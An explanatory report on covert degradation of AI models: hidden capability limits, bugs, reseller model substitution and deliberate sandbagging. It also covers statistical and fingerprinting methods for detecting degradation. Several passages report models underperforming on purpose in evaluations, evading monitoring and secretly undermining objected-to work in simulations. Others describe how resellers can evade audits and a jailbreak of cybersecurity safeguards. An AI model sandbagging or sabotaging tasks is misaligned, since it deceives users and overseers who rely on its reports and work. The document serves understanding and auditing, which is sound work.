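# How discovering covert AI degradation changes user trust and reliance

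## What does it mean for an AI model to underperform covertly?

An AI model degrades covertly when it, or the service around it, performs worse than it could or than its provider promised, and nobody tells the user. This can happen because most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on computers that the user does not control. The user types a request into an app, or a program sends one through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which software reaches the model). Before the answer comes back, the provider can change the instructions that accompany the request, the amount of computation that goes into the answer, or the model itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an information asymmetry. The provider can know what produced an answer, but the user sees only the answer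 and sometimes a little technical data.

An AI model underperforms covertly when it gives a worse answer than it could, or than its provider said it would, and the user is not told that this particular answer is affected. A weak model that a company sells cheaply under its own name is therefore not degraded. A company that announces in general terms that it will weaken some answers, but does not mark them, still degrades its model covertly because users cannot tell whether a given answer is among them. The degradation does not have to be intentional, so it can result from a software bug as well as a policy.

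### Refusals, fallbacks and ordinary errors

A model can give less than the user wanted without hiding it. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 currently does this in two ways when automatic filters flag a request that touches certain risky subjects. According to Anthropic's revised system card (the safety document that accompanies a model's release), a program that sends such a request through the API receives by default an open refusal, with a reason. The consumer apps use a visible fallback, in which a weaker model answers instead and the app tells the user which model it was. Both can be irritating, especially when the filter has wrongly flagged a harmless request. But the user knows what has happened and can rephrase, complain, take the question elsewhere or treat that one answer with more care.

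Ordinary error is harder to separate from covert degradation, because language models make mistakes even when they are working as intended. The two differ in cause, and the text of an answer may not show it. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened a small model and compared its mistakes with those of a smaller model that was weak by nature. When people sorted the mistakes on reasoning questions by type (such as faulty computation, wrong method or misread question), the two models had the same mix. The measured difference was 0.00 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

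On multiple-choice questions, up to 97% of the weakened model's new errors fell on a single answer letter, a pattern that no naturally weak model in the comparison showed. A long run of answers may therefore reveal a degraded model even when one wrong answer would not. The experiment used small models and one main way of weakening them, and other methods may leave different traces or none.

### Four kinds of covert degradation

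Some providers limit a model on purpose. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 with quietly weakened help for developing frontier language models, then reversed the policy within about a day. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the original 319-page system card, but it did not plan to tell users when the policy applied to them. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the passage where Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

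A product change can also lower quality by accident. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of a decline in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in the spring of 2026 to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made the model seem forgetful. Users weren't told because the company didn't know about the bug at first. The same update describes how Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort. Many users disliked the result, but this change falls outside the definition because a message inside the product had explained it to them.

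Model substitution, in which a provider or reseller serves a different or cheaper model than the one the customer named and paid for, is closer to a familiar commercial fraud. According to Cai and colleagues, a provider may do this to save money, since a smaller model or a compressed copy of the same one costs less to run. A more innocent reason they give is that a provider under heavy load may divert requests to whatever model has spare capacity. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put a set of medical exam questions to Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash service and to three unofficial resellers that advertised the same model. Google's service got 83.82% right, while the resellers got only about 37%. The gap does not identify the model that the resellers used, but it does mean that their customers were not getting the performance that the name implied.

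The remaining possibility is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. In 2025, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes did this in tests to avoid losing capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the newer model could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al.) found a closely related behavior in simulations. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined work it had objected to. Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found no unprompted sabotage in four Claude models, but all four could tell the tests from real use when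 asked to.

These results come from tests, many of them designed to provoke the behaviour. They show that models can underperform on purpose and that some do so under pressure. It is unknown whether any paying customer has received a sandbagged answer.

The four kinds look alike to users, since each produces a plausible answer that is worse than it should be, but they differ in who knows about the problem. A company that sets a hidden limit knows about it, and a reseller that swaps models normally does too. A company with an undiscovered bug does not, and when a model sandbags, the provider may be as unaware as the customer. Users who find out can reasonably doubt a company's honesty if it concealed the problem, or its competence if it missed it.

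### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust here means a user's belief that the model and its provider are competent and honest. Reliance is how often she gives the model a task and how often she accepts the result. Automation researchers have long distinguished the two. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) follows John Lee and Katrina See in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system without changing how much they trusted it. Verification is the work a user does to check an answer before using it. A programmer who learns that her coding tool has been unreliable may trust it less and run more tests but still give it every task, so a count of her requests would not show the change.

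Philosophers make a similar distinction, with more emphasis on its moral side. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses Annette Baier's example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits without trusting him to keep them. It is disputed whether software can properly be trusted in this fuller sense. But a company can be, which is one reason to expect users to react differently to a hidden limit than to a bug that made the answers equally bad.

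A user may stop trusting a provider because of how it has behaved, yet keep using its model because the alternatives are worse. Suppose a programmer expects the best available model to complete 90 of every 100 tasks and its nearest rival 80 (the numbers are invented). She then learns that the best model's provider secretly weakens some answers, and she lowers her estimate from 90 to 88. She may now think the company is dishonest, but she still does better by staying until her estimate drops below 80 or the extra work of checking answers outweighs the model's advantage.

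Convenience also encourages reliance, even when trust is low. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, other than trust, that people rely on a system, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but used it more, because it was always available and nobody was there to judge them. One student complained about its mathematics but explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

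Surveys suggest that many people use AI without trusting it. *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (USAFacts, 2026) summarises US Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which 35% of adults said that someone in their household used AI to search for information, and 14% of people trusted such information. Because the first figure is about households and the second is about individuals, they cannot show how many people use AI without trusting it.

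A survey of more than 49,000 software developers by Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, comes closer. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 78.5% of developers used AI tools daily, weekly or monthly, and 46% did not trust the tools' accuracy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24.5% of them used tools whose accuracy they distrusted. The survey predates the episodes of 2026 and covered accuracy rather than honesty, so it gives a starting point but does not measure reactions to hidden degradation.

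### Search, experience and credence goods

How well a user can judge the quality of an answer depends on what kind of economic good the answer is. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguishes qualities that a buyer can judge by inspection before buying, such as the cut of a coat, from those that a buyer can judge only through use, such as the taste of canned tuna. Search goods have mostly the first kind of quality, and experience goods have mostly the second. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) adds credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them, or could judge only at great expense. Repairs and surgery are the standard examples. A patient who feels well after an operation still does not know whether he needed it, and the person who recommended it was often paid for it.

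An AI answer can be a search good, an experience good or a credence good. Most users pay by the month or by the volume of text, so the equivalent of a purchase is acting on an answer. A politer version of an email is close to a search good, since the sender can read it and decide whether she likes it before she sends it. A repair to a computer program is often an experience good, because it can look fine until the program crashes. Advice on whether a contract exposes a small firm to a lawsuit is a credence good for most people who would ask, because even if no lawsuit comes, they can't tell whether the advice was right or the firm was lucky.

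Whether a task's output is a search good or a credence good depends on the person as well as the task. A translation into Portuguese is a search good for someone who reads Portuguese and a credence good for someone who does not. The category may also shift as models improve. The Decoder, in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, lists evaluating research ideas and writing complex software as tasks that future systems could take on and whose quality people could hardly verify.

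The classification does not fully capture covert degradation, because a reader can often tell whether an answer is good enough but rarely whether it is as good as the model could have made it. An engineer who asks an AI model for a faster training method and gets one that saves 10% of the time will probably be satisfied, and nothing in the answer would show her that the AI model could have offered one that saves 30%. So for most open-ended requests, the shortfall resembles a credence good, even when the answer itself does not.

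Labelling the weakened answers would solve most of this problem. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% comes to three requests in every 10,000. If the provider marked those three, the people who sent them could check the answers or use another provider, and everyone else could use their answers as usual. Without labels, a user who wanted to be sure of catching all three would have to check all 10,000. The same is true when a reseller swaps models on a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a TokenRhythm Technologies paper on detecting this practice, describes it as "invisible in any single response". Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so most users of Claude Fable 5 would never have received a weakened answer, but none could have confirmed this from the answers alone. The question is then how people, firms and markets respond when they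 know that some answers are secretly worse but not which ones.

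## What happened when users learned of Claude Fable 5's hidden limits?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. People who read its system card found the hidden limit the same day, and by the end of Wednesday the company had apologised and promised to make the limit visible. On Friday a US government order over a different safeguard took the model offline for almost three weeks. Users therefore had only about three days to react to the secrecy while they still had the model.

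### What Anthropic announced, and where

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that, in the company's view, make it safe to sell to everyone. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn". It described classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If a request set off a classifier, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the user would see the switch. The company expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

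The post left out one new safeguard, which covered requests for help developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. The post referred readers to the system card for Anthropic's wider set of safeguards, and the missing one was there, on page 13 of 319, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. But someone who read only the post would have concluded that Anthropic always tells users when a new safeguard changes their answer.

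Anthropic has since replaced the original paragraph, but Willison (2026) copied out most of it. The limit applied to work such as building the software that spreads training across many chips, or designing the chips themselves. "These safeguards will not be visible to the user," Anthropic wrote. Fable 5 would still answer, but the company would make it less effective through methods such as these:

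- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small add-on to it.

Anthropic expected the limits to have little effect on the model's behaviour outside frontier development. However, the section on model welfare in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company calls apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase these signs of distress.

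Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model in these cases, so this hidden limit applied to the model customers had chosen. Several news reports confused it with the visible safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model when a researcher used it to build an AI, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives a similar description.

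The difference matters because people can look up what Opus 4.8 can do. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, it scored 82.7%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. A user who learns that Opus 4.8 answered her question therefore has some idea of what she lost. But in the paragraph on the hidden limit, Anthropic gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be.

The earliest traces suggest that users learned of the limit by reading Anthropic's system card, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had noticed something odd and found the model rerouting requests. In a thread called *System Card* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a user quoted the paragraph about the limit 52 minutes after someone posted the document. None of the critics whom Goldman quoted pointed to a weakened answer of their own. If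 Anthropic had not disclosed the limit, users might never have found out.

### How many answers would the limit have weakened?

Anthropic expected the 0.03% of traffic that it weakened to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the average is a poor measure of how much those organisations would be affected. If they sent all the weakened requests, the weakened share of their own requests would be 0.03% divided by their share of total traffic.

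| Affected organisations' share of all traffic | Share of their requests weakened |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.3% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 3% | 1% |

The top row describes organisations that make up 0.1% of customers and each send an average amount of traffic. Companies that train language models probably send much more than that, which would place them further down the table. Anthropic did not say how much traffic they send, so these percentages are illustrations, not estimates. The phrase "concentrated in" also allows for some weakened requests from elsewhere. If only 80% of weakened requests came from the affected organisations, the 30% would become 24% and the 3% would become 2.4%.

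Requests would also vary within a company. Suppose Anthropic weakened 3% of a company's requests, all from one team that sends a tenth of the company's traffic. That team would get a weakened answer 30% of the time, while other teams would get none. The team could lose a good deal of work even though the policy hardly affects the average customer.

The 0.03% estimate does not separate requests that Anthropic meant to weaken from harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. The company later said that hiding the limit had kept false positives very low, but it gave no number. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, TheZvi reports that many people on Twitter confidently claimed that the true rate must be much higher. They could not show this, but customers could not check Anthropic's figure either, so it could reassure only people who still believed the company.

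### Why did Anthropic limit the model, and why in secret?

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build AI systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, although it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company also wanted a technical limit that would work on people who ignored the ban. After the backlash, it added a national security reason. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips.

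The same limit would also protect Anthropic from competitors. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes an X user who observed that acting out of sincere concern for safety often looks exactly like acting to entrench one's own power. Outsiders had no good way to tell which motive mattered more, and the secrecy gave them a reason to suspect self-interest.

Anthropic justified hiding the limit on grounds of accuracy and speed. In a statement that Willison reproduces, its developer account said that invisible safeguards had let it "ship quickly with very few false positives". The reasoning was that people who can see when a safeguard acts can learn where its boundaries are, so a visible safeguard has to be either more robust, which takes time to build, or broader, which catches more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard is slower to probe, so it can be narrower.

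This reasoning is sound but incomplete. TheZvi thought the decision was a serious mistake, but he agreed that a visible downgrade makes evasion much easier. He also called the hidden limit the most user-friendly option if judged only by the answers people would get. The visible safeguards were blunt. Understanding AI found that on the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8.

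Anthropic had counted only the requests that its safeguards would affect, not the doubt that unmarked answers cause everyone else. TheZvi illustrated this with invented numbers. He argued that a hidden limit that affects 0.03% of requests but leaves people worried about 3% of them is much worse than openly downgrading 0.3%. In his example, there are 100 suspect answers for every weakened one, and users may check or redo each of them or take the request to another company. The open downgrade affects ten times as many requests, but users don't have to wonder about the other 99.7%.

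The argument depends on how many people worry, and TheZvi had no data on that. Researchers working near the boundary of "frontier development" had the most reason to worry.

TheZvi also partly defended Anthropic, pointing out that every AI company withholds some kinds of answer in ways that users cannot see, for example by training a model to avoid sexual or violent material. But behaviour trained into a model applies to every user, and outsiders can test for it and publish what they find. Fable 5's limit switched on for particular requests, so a tester who got good answers could not be sure that the next person would get them too.

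### The backlash and the reversal

The criticism began within hours. It came from open-source developers who had long disliked Anthropic's closed approach, but also, Goldman reported, from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. They were angry both that Anthropic was withholding help with AI research and that it was doing so secretly.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected mostly to the secrecy. His Interconnects post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned AI". He found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and he asked why Anthropic had not built the same kind of filter for AI research. He said that because it had not, he could not trust the world's best model in his own field. He also suspected that the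 limit had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried that the policy would damage the reputation of AI safety. He called it "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. This damage would also affect people who had no part in the decision, such as researchers at other organisations who ask for restrictions on safety grounds.

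Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. If Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves AI, he argued, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stand still, he said, and power would be less concentrated. The first part doesn't quite follow, because a rival could use the model to overtake Anthropic and so move the frontier forward. His complaint about power does not depend on it, though. Anthropic was keeping for itself a research tool that it denied to others, and it would still be doing so if it told every affected user. (Howard did not want a slowdown at all. His point was that Anthropic's policy did not fit its stated aim.)

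Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect had a similar complaint. In The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, he summed up the company's message to the public as "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research."

Much of the work of safety and academic researchers involves training models or studying their internals, and it was unclear how much of this Anthropic would count as frontier development. Understanding AI reports fears that the restrictions, and especially their secrecy, would keep academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. A benchmark score is of little use if hidden limits may have lowered it.

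On Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic gave way and apologised. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Starting that week, flagged requests would get the same visible fallback or open refusal as requests caught by the other safeguards. Anthropic warned that this would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers. On 11 June, it revised the system card to match and recorded the change in a public changelog.

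The restriction stayed, and an Anthropic help page still listed the frontier-development classifier in September 2026. The reversal removed the secrecy but changed almost nothing else, so it is a rough test of what had angered people.

Some critics were largely satisfied. TheZvi considered the matter mostly solved. He reports that Ball was disappointed it had happened at all but thought Anthropic had quickly done the right thing. Both accepted the remaining safeguards as crude but basically necessary. Willison welcomed the new visibility but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Making the limits visible did not address Howard's objection. Transformer held that none of Anthropic's reasons justified hiding the limit, but that it was still an open question who should decide on access to such models.

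Lambert's response is the most useful for judging whether trust returns. After getting the open filter he had asked for, he added a note to his Interconnects article on 11 June. He praised the quick change and said it dealt with a key concern but "does not fully address the trust that has been broken".

So the secrecy itself did damage. People who accepted Anthropic's right to keep its model from competitors still condemned the hidden limit, and at least one critic remained distrustful after it ended. How common these reactions were among ordinary customers is unknown, because journalists mostly quoted prominent researchers who had chosen to post about the issue. Some well-known users were enthusiastic about the model. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, praised its performance without dwelling on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy called the release "super exciting",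 though he had joined Anthropic the month before.

### The suspension from 12 June to 1 July

Usage figures might have shown how many customers left, but Anthropic cut off all access to the model two days after the reversal. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Willison, whose script sent the model a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

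The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and was unrelated to the hidden limit. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Safety was more concerned, because Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way around them could be a real threat to national security.

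The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own apps and platform the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Anthropic's other models stayed available while the controls were in place, so a customer who needed a substitute in June could have moved to Opus 4.8 as easily as to a competitor.

When Fable 5 returned after the suspension, Anthropic had added a cybersecurity classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that they had to pay for it with usage credits. Before the suspension, Anthropic had planned a similar change for 23 June, so many subscribers would have had a reason to use the model less that summer even if they had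 never heard of the hidden limit.

Some customers also objected from the start to Anthropic keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which it does to help detect misuse. The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted the model internally for this reason. So a company that avoided Fable 5 in June may have been worried about its data, tired of false positives or angry about the secrecy. A fall in use in the second half of June is not evidence of lost trust, because the model was switched off. Spending data from July onwards reflect the suspension, the new classifier and the new way of charging as well as the reaction to the hidden limit.

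## How can users tell that a model has been degraded?

Users found out about Fable 5's hidden limit because Anthropic had written it down. Without such a document, users have to infer degradation from the answers, and a few bad ones are weak evidence. Language models' output is partly random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. The tasks also change, since programmers tend to give harder work to a tool they have come to rely on. Expectations rise too. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, published during a wave of complaints in April 2026, mentions the rival explanation that people get used to what once felt magical and start to notice the flaws.

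### How many answers does it take?

Suppose a coding tool completes 80% of a programmer's tasks, and she gives it 100 tasks a week. Even if the tool doesn't change, it will complete 75 or fewer in about one week out of eight. In any given week, about 130 out of 1,000 such programmers will have a result that low by chance, and some will post about it. If the tool's true success rate had dropped to 75%, a little over half of the programmers would have a result that low. A bad week is therefore some evidence that the tool has got worse, but it is far from proof.

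A better test compares success rates before and after the suspected change. The number of tasks needed in each period is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (statisticians call this 80% power). For a fall from 80% to 75%, n is about 1,100. Our programmer would need 11 weeks of records from before the change and 11 from after it, with equally hard tasks throughout.

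Degradation is harder to detect when it affects only some requests, because the unaffected requests keep the overall success rate closer to normal. In this table, affected requests succeed 60% of the time instead of 80%.

| Share of requests affected | Overall success rate | Tasks needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 80 |
| 25% | 75% | 1,100 |
| 10% | 78% | 6,500 |
| 1% | 79.8% | 630,000 |

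If a tenth as many requests are affected, detecting the degradation takes roughly a hundred times as much testing. At the 0.03% share that Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, a tester would need to sample about 10,000 requests at random for a 95% chance of including even one affected request (1 − 0.9997ⁿ ≈ 0.95 at n = 10,000), and would still have to recognise it.

Random sampling is also the wrong way to look for a limit on one subject. A benchmark of school mathematics, biology and everyday programming may contain no requests to build training software, so Fable 5 could have scored the same with or without the limit. For a team at an AI company that knew where to look, nine requests would have given a 95% chance of receiving at least one weakened answer if the limit affected 30% of the team's requests. But the team would have had no unrestricted version to compare the answers with.

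### Checking which model is answering

Model substitution is easier to investigate because an auditor can often obtain the genuine model. The simplest method, asking the service which model it is running, is unreliable. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer but not their size, and that a hidden instruction to claim another identity defeated the test in most cases. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, even though no one was trying to deceive the user.

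Auditors can also train a classifier to recognise each model's style. Earlier work cited by Cai and colleagues found that such classifiers are about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same family. When Cai's team tried to distinguish models from compressed copies, which store the same weights less precisely, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance.

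A more general test compares whole distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect repeated answers to the same prompts from the suspect service and from a trusted copy of the model. They then measure how similar the texts are as strings of characters, and calculate

gap = similarity within the first set + similarity within the second set − 2 × similarity between the sets

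If both sets of answers come from the same model, two answers from different sets should be about as alike as two from the same set, so the gap between these similarities should be near zero. To judge whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the gap each time. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the changes the researchers tried.

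In the summer of 2024, they applied it to commercial services that hosted Meta's openly available Llama models. Of 31 services, 11 produced answers that differed from those of Meta's own version. A difference can come from compression, a watermark or further training, so it does not by itself show that a service was cheating. The test also does not measure whether the answers are worse. Cai and colleagues found that even copies of the same model at a reputable host could differ considerably because of the software that ran them. Even with randomness turned off, the answers they got from hosted services never exactly matched those from their own copies.

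*API-TAIL* adds that hosts choose settings such as randomness and the penalty for repetition, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a host with one reference setup can mistake an unusual setting for a different model.

The test also struggles with partial substitution. When a compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance. Ordinary benchmarks were no more sensitive to compression: Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.84%. (A loss that small may not matter to most customers, though they would still be paying for something they did not get.)

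Zhang and colleagues, who tested resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash with medical questions, also ran the distribution test on three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered both mathematics and science questions differently from OpenAI's. The test found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro at any of the three on questions from a mathematics competition. However, a reseller that passes could still give different answers to questions the auditor didn't ask.

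### Fingerprints, and how resellers can evade them

Newer audits use short questions whose answers are characteristic of a model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of what a model knows, where models differ most, and tests this method on 16 commercial services from eight model families. Other methods use requests for random numbers, because models strongly favor certain numbers.

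Those habits are less stable than auditors assumed. Tian found that Google's Gemma, when asked for a random digit, answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. An auditor who calibrated the test on fresh conversations would have wrongly accused every honest seller of Gemma when testing in long ones. Calibrated the same way, the test flagged a genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations.

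Audit questions are also often easy to tell apart from real requests. A simple classifier recognised 98% of audit questions of the main kinds while misclassifying 1% of real requests, so a dishonest reseller could send suspected audits to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. Factual questions of the *KBF* type were much harder to spot. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites another evasion, in which the seller trains a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

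Tian also describes a subtler fraud, in which a reseller answers the first four turns of a conversation with the model the customer paid for and then switches to a cheaper one. Each new message resends the whole conversation, so the later turns cost the most, and switching after four of eight turns saved 52–61% of the bill. The cheaper model also picks up the style of the earlier answers. When Claude Haiku replaced Claude Sonnet this way, a classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%.

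His remedy is to send the same conversation to the official model several times and check whether the reseller's reply stands out from the official ones. After four turns, this caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. It took 16 extra requests, which cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. A business could afford this occasionally, but one alarm would not prove that the reseller had substituted another model. If one session in ten involved a substitute, about 62% of alarms would be correct.

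### Token probabilities and attested hardware

Auditing is easier when the provider returns token probabilities with the answer. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some services share these probabilities. An auditor who has a copy of the model can run the same text through it and compare the results. Cai and colleagues considered this the strongest software method, able to detect compression or a minor version change, although different chips and software also shift the probabilities slightly. However, the provider decides whether to share them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned probabilities for the top 20 candidates at each step, and Anthropic returned none.

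Attested hardware goes further by running the model in a sealed part of the chip, which issues a cryptographic statement of what software and model it loaded. The customer checks that statement against a published one. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small Llama model, using the sealed chip reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word. The larger obstacle is that providers have to adopt the system and publish enough about their software for customers to check the statement.

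Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. An outside auditor places a secret statistical pattern in the reasoning summaries that some models show alongside their answers. The auditor can later check for the pattern without access to the provider's computers. This method also needs the provider's cooperation, and a genuine summary does not guarantee that the same model wrote the answer.

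All the methods that use only a model's answers need a trustworthy reference to compare them with. A reseller's customers can use the official service, but if the official provider weakens its own closed model, that reference gets worse too. Users can save old answers and repeat the same prompts later, which may reveal a change. This would not have revealed Fable 5's limit, which was there from the first day. Users of the leading closed models therefore mostly have to rely on their own experience, each other's reports and what the companies admit.

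### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that the tool had become careless and gave up too early. Anthropic investigated the reports but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

The most detailed complaint came on 2 April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" and supported this with her logs. VentureBeat reports that the logs covered 6,852 sessions, 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a test). She estimated that the model's reasoning had become much shorter since February, and found that it had begun to edit code before studying it. According to Claw Times, citing The Register, the average number of times it read code before an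 edit dropped from 6.6 to 2.

With this much data, chance was an unlikely explanation. But the logs came from ordinary work, not from a fixed set of tasks repeated over time, so they could not show whether the model or the tool around it had changed.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the tool had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen and the saved logs since February to save time, so an analysis of those logs could find less reasoning than had taken place. He acknowledged two real changes. On 9 February, the new model Opus 4.6 had begun adjusting its own thinking time, and in early March the company had lowered the default effort from high to medium and notified users in the product. One programmer answered that he had not known about the lower setting until the quality "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work because of it.

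On 12 April, a group called BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its BridgeBench test of hallucination (made-up answers), and from second place to tenth. Many people shared the post as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, then noticed that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from one result that nobody had repeated. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether the model had declined.

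Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes widespread speculation that it was saving on computation. In late March, the company had tightened usage limits at busy hours, a change it expected to affect about 7% of users. Cherny called the claim of secret weakening false. On 11 April, his colleague Thariq Shihipar denied that Anthropic degraded its models to serve demand and said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. It had fixed a serious bug in Claude Code the day before.

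Anthropic described that bug in its postmortem of 23 April, where it traced the complaints to three changes. The first, made seven weeks earlier, was a lower default effort, which lasted from 4 March to 7 April. Anthropic had lowered the default because long reasoning sometimes made the tool appear frozen, and its tests had found only a slight loss of intelligence. In the postmortem, it called this the wrong tradeoff.

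The bug ran from 26 March to 10 April. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug also made the tool reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored. Anthropic thinks this is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast, a complaint that had seemed to be about billing.

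The third change lasted from 16 to 20 April. To make the model less wordy, Anthropic had told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and normally no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests run after the complaints showed a 3% drop on one test. If that meant a fall from 80% to 77%, a user would need about 2,900 tasks before the change and 2,900 after it to detect the drop reliably.
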